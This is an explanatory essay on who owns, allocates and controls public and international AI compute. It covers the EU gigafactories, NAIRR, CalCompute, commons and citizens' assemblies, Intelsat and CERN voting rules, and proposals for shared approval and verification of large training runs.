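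The press usually describes the EU's plan for seven AI gigafactories as a €30 billion plan. About €20 billion of that should come from private investors (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*). The EU itself has firmly committed only around €1 billion (Open Future, 2026, *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories*). Each of the four medium sites would get €100 million and each of the three large ones €200 million, and national governments must at least match this. The EU could add up to €4 billion in a second phase if its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028, provides the money.

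The EU's payments to a site cannot exceed 17 per cent of the cost of its computing equipment. If national governments match that and pay no more, the public contribution is at most 34 per cent. Governments receive computing time in proportion to what they pay, and the consortium allocates the rest. A public governance body, made up of the Commission and the governments that fund the site, can veto a change of ownership that affects public interests, a significant change in the site's strategic purpose, or a foreign customer that raises security concerns. It cannot choose which European laboratory or company uses the private two-thirds of the computing time.

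When the Governing Board decides matters concerning a site's public governance body, each government's share of the votes depends on how much it contributes. Suppose one government pays €120 million towards a large site and another pays €80 million. The Commission has 50 per cent of the votes, the first government 30 per cent and the second 20 per cent, and a decision needs 75 per cent. The Commission can therefore pass a decision with only the first government's support, but not with only the second's.

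Hyperscalers may rent large parts of a gigafactory. They can run their part as they like and may be exempt from most of the tender's rules on European control, although the site must still screen its end users. In March, KI Bundesverband (2026), the German AI industry association, had asked EuroHPC JU to exclude any consortium dominated by a non-European cloud company. The tender partly meets this request by requiring that Europeans control the consortium's lead member.

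The programme is running late. The European Commission's *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe’s AI and quantum capabilities* (2026) promised a call for bids by the end of March. When the Council adopted the regulation in January, ten governments, including those of France, Germany and Poland, voted for it but complained that they had not been shown drafts of the contracts they were expected to commit to within weeks (Council of the European Union's *Written Procedure* (2026)). Bids for the large sites were due on 3 December. EuroHPC JU has given bidders for the medium sites until February 2027 so that governments can finish their budget procedures (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)).

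### The National AI Research Resource

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is meant to give American researchers and students computing time, data and software. In late 2020 Congress passed a law that created only a task force to plan it. In January 2023 the task force proposed a budget of $2.6 billion over six years. Members of Congress introduced the CREATE AI Act, which would establish NAIRR, in 2023 and again in 2025, but Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025.

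The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university research outside medicine, started a pilot in January 2024 under an executive order from President Biden. President Trump revoked the order a year later, but the NSF kept the pilot going, and his administration's AI plan of July 2025 supported it. The NSF then offered up to $35 million over five years for an organisation to run a permanent operations centre.

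The pilot let researchers apply for time on machines at universities and federal laboratories, or for credits from companies, rather than building a large computer of its own. Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and other support, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. By the summer of 2025 the pilot had supported more than 400 research teams.

The NSF and its partner agencies decide which applications the pilot accepts after experts have reviewed them. The pilot has no governing board with fixed votes. The task force had proposed a steering committee of federal agencies, advised by separate committees of users and outside experts. Users would not have had a vote on the steering committee.

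### CalCompute

The California Legislature's *CA SB53*, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is best known for its safety rules for AI developers, but it also creates a consortium to design a public computing cluster called CalCompute. According to an analysis from the California State Assembly, the cluster is to support AI research and safety testing. Under the bill's text on Counsel Stack, it is to include "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform", within the University of California if possible. California's law therefore provides for public ownership, which the EU has moved away from for its largest sites.

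The consortium is to have 14 members. The state's secretary of government operations, who works for the governor, appoints eight, four from universities and national laboratories and four technical experts. Leaders of the legislature appoint the other six, three from labour organisations and three from groups such as consumer advocates. None of the other programmes described here reserves seats for workers or consumers. But the members only design CalCompute, and the consortium dissolves once it delivers its report, due on 1 January 2027.

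The consortium cannot form until the legislature provides money. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, reported in spring 2026 that the legislature had provided none. In August, the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* still listed no report. An outside group has asked for donations through Manifund's *CalCompute Framework Report Research Funding* to write the report itself.

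| Question | EuroHPC supercomputers | Planned gigafactories | NAIRR pilot | CalCompute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides whether to build? | The Governing Board and the host country | Companies propose sites; the Governing Board selects them | Agencies, universities and companies, each for its own machines | The legislature, through the budget |
| Who owns it? | EuroHPC JU, at least for the largest machines | The consortium | The same agencies, universities and companies | A public body, preferably the University of California |
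| Who allocates its use? | EuroHPC JU and the host country, each for its own share | Governments for the time they buy; the consortium for the rest | The NSF and partner agencies | Undecided |
| Who can inspect it? | EU auditors, and the public through document requests | The public governance body, with a yearly audit of the EU's time | Congress and federal auditors | The legislature |
| Who can stop or change it? | The Governing Board | The public governance body, for major changes | The agencies and Congress | The legislature |

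### An application for computing time

Suppose a small European company wants to train a translation model on a EuroHPC machine and needs 100,000 GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip. The company applies online, chooses a machine and explains what it wants to do and why it needs that much time. For 50,000 hours or less, it could have used a faster route and had an answer within days.

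EuroHPC JU first checks that the company is eligible, and the centre that hosts the machine checks that the software will run there. Independent experts then score the proposal on its quality, its likely impact and how well the company has planned the work. EuroHPC JU awards computing time to the best proposals until none is left. The company must report its results afterwards. An allocation of 100,000 GPU-hours on JUPITER is equivalent to using the whole machine for about four hours.

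The Governing Board has more power over allocation than the experts, who only compare applications with one another under rules the board writes. The 2026 regulation requires the board to make the computing time that the EU will buy at gigafactories free for public bodies, for small companies' own innovation and for industrial research funded by certain EU programmes. The board can write separate rules for projects it considers strategic, and it must intervene if one type of user gets far less time than its demand would justify. Companies and researchers can influence these decisions through an advisory board, but the people affected by the resulting AI systems have no role in them.

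Tilde, a Latvian language software company, was one of four winners of a similar contest in 2024, a European competition for developers of large AI models. It received two million GPU-hours on LUMI, a EuroHPC machine in Finland. In September 2025 it released TildeOpen, a model with 30 billion parameters for European languages, which anyone can download.

### How large is public compute?

To convert a stock of chips into H100-equivalents, one multiplies the number of chips by their speed relative to an H100:

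H100-equivalents = number of chips × (speed of one chip ÷ speed of one H100)

The tender sets its requirement for gigafactories in H100-equivalents, and medium sites need only 75,000. Stan therefore overstates the requirement in writing that each gigafactory would have at least 100,000 cutting-edge chips. A chip in Nvidia's GB200 servers is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, so even a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 40,000 of these chips.

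| System | H100-equivalents | Share of Prometheus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JUPITER, in operation | 24,000 | 3% |
| One large gigafactory, first phase (minimum) | 40,000 | 5% |
| One large gigafactory, full size (minimum) | 100,000 | 13% |
| All seven gigafactories, full size (minimum) | 600,000 | 79% |
| Meta's Prometheus, May 2026 | 760,000 | 100% |

El Capitan, a publicly owned system at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, is larger than JUPITER. It has about 44,500 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100, but it is used mainly for weapons simulation. The seven gigafactories together must reach at least 930 megawatts of electric power, slightly less than the planned capacity of two of the 17 buildings at PORTS-Pike.

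Consortia may build more than the minimum, but they will get no extra EU money for it. The first gigafactories will probably open in the second half of 2028. If the largest private site kept growing at its recent pace, it would by then have doubled about four more times since May 2026, and a large gigafactory would open with less than 1 per cent of that site's capacity.

The funding gap in the United States is just as wide. At its rate of spending on compute in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would spend the equivalent of the NAIRR task force's proposed six-year budget in about 24 days.

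### Research, scrutiny and a public option

Advocates of public AI, such as the Mozilla Foundation, say it would let researchers work on problems that companies ignore. Academic researchers do need more computing power. In a 2024 Brown University survey of 50 scientists at 35 institutions, two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources at three out of five or lower. The survey was small, but few academics seem to disagree with it.

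Researchers have also trained open models on public machines. In 2022 BigScience, a volunteer project of more than 1,000 researchers, trained the language model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and covers 46 languages. In 2025 Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national computing centre released Apertus, which has up to 70 billion parameters. They trained it on a public machine, using up to about 4,000 chips, and published its training method and data sources. Neither model matched the best commercial models of its time, but outsiders can study how Apertus was made in a way that is impossible with a closed model.

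These examples suggest that public compute is useful even though it is too small for training frontier models. A researcher does not need a gigawatt to test how a model stores facts or to build a translator for Latvian. The EU says the gigafactories are meant for frontier training.

Public compute could also help outsiders check private AI systems by giving them chips to run safety tests. This works for open-weight models but helps much less with closed ones, because their developers still decide whether researchers can see inside them. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that public compute and open weights each fail without the other, because with open weights alone only chip owners can audit large models, and a public body that hands out access to closed models becomes another gatekeeper. The 2026 regulation partly combines the two by letting the EU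 give free computing time to projects that develop open frontier models. The EU must choose these projects through an EU-wide competition.

The most ambitious claim is that governments could provide a public option, a service that anybody can use instead of a private one. Roosevelt similarly hoped that TVA's electricity prices would become a "yardstick" for private utilities. Grant programmes cannot provide such an option, because people who need a chatbot right away won't apply to a panel of experts for access. The gigafactory tender comes closer, because governments will use 40 to 50 per cent of the initial computing time they buy for ready-made AI services, mainly for public administrations and small companies. But the consortium may supply these services with commercial models, so the public body might be reselling a private product.

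### Suppliers, operators and politicians

A public owner of a computer still depends on the companies that supply it. JUPITER runs on Nvidia chips, and the gigafactories will probably depend on American chips too. The tender requires plans for European-controlled software within four years of opening but only encourages European chips. According to european.cloud (2026), bids are judged partly on measures against dependence on a single supplier. Such measures could help, since large machines such as LUMI and El Capitan already run on AMD chips, but AMD is also American. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced export rules that would have capped sales of advanced chips to 17 of the 27 EU countries. The Trump administration withdrew them in May, before companies had to comply.

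In 2021 AI Now and Data & Society, two American research institutes, warned that NAIRR could strengthen the largest technology companies if it bought its computing from them. This concern applied only partly to the pilot, which used many public machines but also received some support from Nvidia and Microsoft. Those companies could decide what to donate and for how long.

Lovén thinks that programmes like the gigafactories are prone to capture through procurement, because governments tend to favour a few national champions. It is too early to say whether this will happen in Europe, but the design makes it possible. Only large companies can raise several billion euros, and a government that has promised to buy from a site for five years will not want it to fail. Some equipment suppliers may also belong to the consortium that buys from them, in which case the regulation requires stronger safeguards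 against conflicts of interest. Selznick's account of TVA's farm programme suggests that it also matters who helps to write the public sector's requirements, because a group can gain influence that way without holding a vote.

Others worry that politicians will influence who can use public compute. In the spring of 2025 the NSF cancelled more than 1,000 research grants, many of them on misinformation or on bringing under-represented groups into science, because they no longer fitted its priorities. The NSF also runs the NAIRR pilot, so a researcher who needs the pilot's computing time to study political bias in AI has reason to be careful. One reply is that private owners can also refuse users for political reasons, and voters cannot remove them. A better reply is that governments can reduce the risk by how they design programmes. EuroHPC JU's machines are in many countries, and each host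 controls part of the computing time, so no single government can shut a researcher out of all of them. NAIRR has much weaker protection because it has depended on executive orders and agency discretion.

### Compute as a commons

The irrigation communities Ostrom studied governed a shared resource under rules that the users made themselves. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies her eight design principles to AI, including clear boundaries, monitors who answer to the users, penalties that increase with the seriousness of the offence, and cheap ways to settle disputes. Garrido-Merchán emphasizes the principle that most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them, because neither private firms nor state regulators work that way.

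Compute fits Ostrom's theory only partly. She studied resources that one user can deplete and that are hard to keep people out of. An hour of chip time used by one project is gone for everyone else, but an operator can easily shut a user out. Compute is therefore a commons only if its owner decides to run it as one. Garrido-Merchán accepts that some AI resources are easier to keep people out of than others, and says that collective decision-making is what makes something a commons.

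He lists EuroHPC and NAIRR among existing examples, and Lovén calls them "public-compute cooperatives". Both descriptions are too generous because users cannot change the programmes' rules, though the programmes do have clear boundaries and some monitoring. Lovén notes that such bodies move gatekeeping from investors to whoever designs the allocation rules, which fairly describes the Governing Board's role.

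SURF, which runs the Dutch national supercomputer, is a true co-operative owned by more than 100 universities, colleges, research institutes and teaching hospitals. They approve its plans and budget through a members' council, but the Dutch research council awards the larger shares of computing time after expert review. Because the members are institutions, a student or junior researcher has a say only if their university gives them one. SURF shows that users can own and run a national computer for decades. But its machine has only hundreds of AI chips, and public research money pays for most of it, so it provides little evidence about whether a co-operative could finance a gigafactory.

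### Elected seats and citizens' assemblies

Some advocates want people outside research and industry to help set priorities for public compute. One way is to elect members of the body that sets them. Turnout in electric co-operative elections is low, and interest in a computing board would probably be even lower.

Another way is to reserve seats for people affected by the decisions. California did this in 2004, when voters approved $3 billion for a stem cell research agency whose 29-member board included patient advocates as well as university leaders. The advocates could vote on grants. But the universities on the board also received much of the money, and in 2012 the Institute of Medicine, a national advisory body, warned that too many members had conflicts of interest. Members from institutions eligible for grants then agreed to stop voting on them. The University of California may be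 both CalCompute's host and its largest user, so CalCompute's designers could adopt that rule from the start.

Citizens' assemblies give their members time and expert advice, then ask them for recommendations. Organisers choose the members by lottery and balance the group by age, region and education, so an organised lobby would find it harder to fill an assembly with its supporters than to sway an election with a low turnout. Belgium held an assembly on AI in early 2024, when it chaired the EU's Council. Sixty residents met over three weekends and agreed on nine messages about how Europe should develop and use AI. The organisers handed these to politicians, who did not have to act on them. The panel shows that ordinary people can form considered views on AI policy in a few days, but it had no budget or computing time to allocate.

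There is no well-known case of a citizens' assembly or an elected public board allocating time on a large AI computer. An assembly could choose broad aims, such as medical research or tools for small languages, and leave the scoring of applications to experts, much as the Governing Board does now, because a random group of citizens cannot judge whether a machine learning proposal is sound. In a trial, EuroHPC JU could reserve just 5 per cent of JUPITER's time for aims that an assembly had chosen. This would provide about 10 million GPU-hours a year, five times what Tilde received.

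## Intelsat and CERN as models for a shared international project

European governments already share supercomputers through EuroHPC JU, but none of those machines is large enough to train the most capable AI models. People who want several countries to build such models together usually look to Intelsat, which owned the first worldwide system of communications satellites, and CERN, which runs a particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Both let governments share the cost of expensive equipment, but they divided votes very differently.

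### Intelsat's first agreement

The United States could have built a satellite system alone in the early 1960s. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), it chose to work with other countries because it expected the telephone company AT&T to serve only the profitable routes between rich countries, and because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to set up a global system with other nations. The president appointed three of COMSAT's 15 directors.

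The first Intelsat agreement opened for signature in August 1964. Members owned the satellites jointly, and each member's quota determined both how much it paid and how many votes it had. The quotas reflected expected use, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States had 61 per cent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966). COMSAT managed the system and cast the American votes.

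The United States could win an ordinary vote alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, user charges and large contracts, had a stricter rule:

votes in favour ≥ votes of the largest member + 12.5

The other members had only 39 votes in total, so nothing on this list could pass without the United States. But the United States also needed 12.5 votes from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5, so at least one European country had to agree. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the requirement for some decisions fell to 8.5, exactly the number those three held, so a united Europe could delay these decisions but not stop them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

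Countries that joined later could hold at most 17 per cent between them, and the original members' quotas shrank in proportion. The American share, initially 61 per cent, could therefore fall no lower than about 50.6 per cent (61 × 0.83).

### How the United States lost its majority

The Europeans accepted these terms partly because the agreement was temporary. It required the United States to call a conference on permanent arrangements within a few years, and both sides expected the American technical lead to shrink by then. Forethought describes this as the United States trading long-term influence for speed and early control.

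The permanent agreement, INTELSAT (1971), took effect in 1973 and tied each member's investment, and most of its votes, to its use of the satellites. No member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes on the board, and the other board members shared any excess equally. A decision needed either two-thirds of the votes, from at least four board members, or the support of all but three board members, however many votes they held, so even a member with 40 per cent could not block a decision alone. COMSAT had lost its role as manager by 1979, and its share of Intelsat had fallen to about a fifth by the late 1990s.

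Competition then weakened the members' reasons for staying together. Regional satellites took business from Intelsat in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables took more in the 1990s. Intelsat had to charge everyone the same price for the same service, so when competition forced prices down in rich countries, poor countries paid less too. Rich members lost interest in this arrangement, and after the Cold War the United States had less need for the goodwill it created. Members turned Intelsat into a private company in 2001.

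Intelsat's members shared control of it for 37 years, which is a good record. But that arrangement depended on members having few other ways to send a call across an ocean, whereas a country that wants AI compute can already rent it from several companies.

### One vote each at CERN

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bases each member's contribution on its national income. In 2026 Germany pays 20.4 per cent, Britain 15.1, France 13.0 and Estonia 0.2, according to CERN. Each of the 25 members has one vote on the governing council. A simple majority decides most matters, but the budget and large new programmes need a two-thirds majority. The convention forbids work for military purposes and requires the laboratory to publish its results or otherwise make them available.

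The countries that pay most have more power than this suggests. Before the council votes on a budget, a finance committee makes a recommendation. Under rules from CERN (2022), two-thirds of the member states that vote must support the recommendation, and those supporters must pay at least 70 per cent of the contributions of those present and 51 per cent of the total. On the 2026 figures, Germany could block a budget recommendation with the help of Britain, France or Italy if every member attended. The reason for the rule, according to an undated draft resolution from CERN, is that financial decisions should have enough support from those who fund them.

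CERN's members pay 1.23 billion Swiss francs a year (roughly $1.5 billion), which would cover less than a fifth of the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre. CERN's openness is also easier to maintain than an AI project's would be, because its discoveries seldom have immediate commercial or military value and members therefore lose little by sharing them.

### What "CERN for AI" means

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for plans with conflicting aims. CLAIRE, a network of European AI researchers, has campaigned since 2018 for a shared research centre that would help Europe keep its scientists. In February 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen compared the planned AI gigafactories to CERN, although private consortia will own them. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has suggested a CERN-like project to take the last steps towards AGI jointly and carefully.

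CERN's duty to publish suits a research centre but would be a bad rule for a laboratory whose models can break into computer networks. However, a shared project that kept such models secret would lose much of what makes CERN attractive as an example.

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a more drastic arrangement, the Multinational AGI Consortium. It would be the only organisation allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a ban on everyone else. CERN, by contrast, has never had the right to stop others from building an accelerator.

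### Intelsat for AGI

The most detailed plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty. It tentatively favours such a project, describes itself as work in progress and says many of its specifics are probably wrong.

The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. The project would hire one or more AI companies to train models in runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Half of its compute would be in the United States. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres, and each country would hold part of the encrypted model if this was technically possible. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project. Other countries that complied would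 get a share of the profits and limited access to the models. Countries that did not comply would lose all AI-related trade.

The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and six of the nine founders. The other eight founders would have 15 per cent between them, bringing the founders' total to 67 per cent, just over two-thirds. If a founder with more than about a third of a per cent of the votes disagreed, the rest would need support from countries that joined later.

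The plan has a gap, however, because companies could buy up to 23 per cent of the project but could not vote. If they bought the full 23 per cent and the votes attached to those shares disappeared, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent. The need for six founders would then be the only limit on American control of major decisions.

| Question | Intelsat from 1973 | CERN | Forethought's plan |
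| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides whether to build? | The board, with votes based on use | The council, with one vote per country | The board, where the United States has a majority |
| Who owns it? | Intelsat | CERN | The project owns the models; countries and companies own the project |
| Who allocates its use? | The board, at equal prices | Management, after scientific review | The board, with a stricter rule for releasing models |
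| Who can inspect it? | Members, through reports and accounts | Members, and the public through published results and accounts | Mainly members, because the models would be secret |
| Who can stop or change it? | The board, and members by amending the treaty | The council | The board, and founders' leaders through the shutdown switches |

### Approval for very large training runs

Countries could share control over AI training without building anything together. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and 17 co-authors discuss whether the riskiest training runs should need the consent of several parties. Broadly, a developer would describe the planned run, and the chips would work together at the scale it needed only after enough parties had approved it with a digital signature.

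Each party's power depends on how many signatures a training run requires. If any three of five parties can approve a run, no single party can start or stop one, but three can block it together. If all five must sign, each has a veto. Under either rule, the parties gain veto power over training but no allocation power, because the developer still decides who may use the finished model. Sastry and colleagues present the idea as something to explore, and warn that badly designed controls on compute could harm privacy and centralise power.

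Forethought's draft treaty would require approval for training runs above 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. An H100 chip might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training, about 40 per cent of its peak speed at 16-bit arithmetic. At that rate, Meta's Prometheus, with 760,000 H100-equivalents, would reach the threshold in about 38 days, while JUPITER, the largest EuroHPC machine, would need more than three years. The rule would affect almost no academic work for now. But better training methods will let developers do more with the same number of operations, so the threshold would have to fall over time and eventually affect more people.

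The parties would also have to check that nobody trained a large model in secret. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors could later ask the developer to show which data and calculations had produced that record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. It concludes that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that much of the technology did not exist yet or had not faced serious attempts to defeat it. An agreement signed now would have to rely heavily on inspectors and informants.

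### The same countries under three voting rules

Suppose a project includes the United States with 72 per cent of the world's AI compute and China with 10 per cent, the Epoch AI estimates given earlier, and nine smaller members with 2 per cent each. The real distribution is less even. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put the whole European Union at less than 5 per cent in 2025, and Epoch AI calls the roles of Germany, Japan and France marginal.

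Under Intelsat's 1964 rule, votes would equal these shares. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone with its 72 votes, but an important decision would need 12.5 more, for a total of 84.5.

Under CERN's rule, each of the 11 members would have one vote, and an important decision would need eight votes. The nine smaller members could therefore outvote the United States and China together. However, CERN's additional rule for budgets would probably give the United States a veto over them if it paid more than 30 per cent of the total.

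Intelsat's later rule would cap the American vote at 40 and divide the excess of 32 equally among the other ten members. Each would gain 3.2 votes, which would give China 13.2 and each smaller member 5.2.

| Rule | American votes | Who can pass an important decision | Who can block one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intelsat, 1964 | 72 of 100 | The United States with China and two smaller members, or with seven smaller members | The United States alone, or China with three smaller members |
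| CERN | 1 of 11 | Any eight members | Any four members |
| Intelsat, from 1973 | 40 of 100 | The United States with China and three smaller members, or with six smaller members; or any eight members | The United States with any three others, or China with four smaller members |

The United States would probably refuse the CERN rule, and the others would gain little from the 1964 rule. The capped rule is a more promising compromise because the United States would keep great influence but would need three allies to block anything. If China stayed out, the American share would rise to 80 per cent under the 1964 rule but stay at 40 per cent under the capped one.

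Basing votes on compute has problems that did not arise with telephone calls. Pilz and colleagues caution that a machine's location does not show who owns or has access to it. A data centre in Finland that an American company owns and a German company rents could count towards the votes of any of the three countries. Members could also gain votes by building more compute, which is a bad incentive if the project is meant to slow a race.

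### A looser coalition, and what governments have agreed

Writing for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Phillips-Robins, Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil propose a loose coalition of democracies without a formal international structure. Members would speed up approval of one another's data centres, coordinate policy on critical minerals, do joint research on safety and security, and adopt common rules for reporting incidents.

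Their argument rests on a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. A one-year delay costs an American site about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. Building takes about 24 months in the United States and 42 in Germany. A government that can shorten the wait can therefore ask for something in return, and the three researchers suggest clean energy, investment in the grid or tax commitments. They also argue that a bloc with even a single-digit share of the world's compute could gain bargaining power if it could credibly threaten to take that compute offline.

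This plan is far easier to carry out than an Intelsat for AGI, but it gives members no vote on how anyone uses compute. It could also weaken local control, because faster reviews usually leave residents less time to object.

Governments have so far agreed to much less than any of these plans would require, and no agreement they have signed gives one country a vote over another's compute. Pax Silica, an American initiative that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy call a good first step, aims to secure the supply chain for AI. Japan, South Korea and Britain were among the first countries to sign its non-binding declaration in December 2025. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined the following month, so not all its members are democracies. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. China has proposed a World AI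 Cooperation Organization. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a binding treaty, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

### Do governments' votes represent citizens?

An international body puts more steps between voters and decisions. Citizens elect a government, which appoints a delegate, who votes on a board that supervises a director. Intelsat's American delegate came from a private company. CERN gives Estonia the same vote as Germany, which has about 60 times as many people. Under its terms of reference, CERN's finance committee keeps its documents confidential unless it decides otherwise.

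Parliaments can correct some of this by refusing to ratify a treaty, attaching conditions to their country's contribution, or questioning its delegate in public. For most of the world, the alternative is having no vote at all. A German voter has almost no influence over what OpenAI or the US government does with AI, so even a weak vote through the German government would be an improvement. American voters have more to lose, because a treaty could limit what Congress can change later.

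### Would a shared project concentrate power?

An international project with a monopoly on frontier training would have even fewer rivals than the single national project discussed earlier. Forethought lists concentration and abuse of power among the disadvantages of an international project compared with regulated private development, but argues that each country would demand checks on the project because it would fear losing power to the others. A coalition of democracies is also less likely than a single country to be run by someone who wants to be a dictator.

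That is reasonable as long as the members can enforce the checks. Half of the compute would be in the United States, where American troops could seize the buildings. A shutdown switch would help only if it still worked after a seizure, and it could not erase a copy of a model already moved elsewhere. Splitting the encrypted model among the founders protects better against this, but the model has to be decrypted somewhere to run, and whoever controls those machines may be able to copy it.

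Intelsat's temporary agreement offers a further safeguard, and Forethought's draft includes a similar one. Under the draft, members would negotiate permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's version worked in the 1960s because the American lead was shrinking. If AGI gave the United States a growing lead, its partners would have much less to bargain with when the talks began.

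### Rivals that stay out

The Soviet Union never joined early Intelsat and launched its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971. Its absence did little harm, because most Soviet long-distance traffic was domestic and Intersputnik remained small. China has much stronger reasons to build advanced AI than the Soviet Union had to build a rival satellite network, and a project that excluded China might convince its leaders that they had to race.

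Forethought would invite China to join later, because it assumes the United States would not accept China as a founder. It would also exclude Taiwan from the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely, even though the project would depend on chips made in Taiwan. Supporters defend starting small by arguing that Intelsat took only two years to set up because the United States avoided the UN and negotiated with a few allies first. Countries that did not join could still benefit if they followed the project's rules.

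That would probably not be enough for China, which would have to give up frontier training in return for limited access to models that a rival largely controlled. An agreement between the United States and China to approve each other's largest training runs would require less of both, since neither would have to share its models. But it would depend more than any other plan on verification methods that engineers have not yet built.
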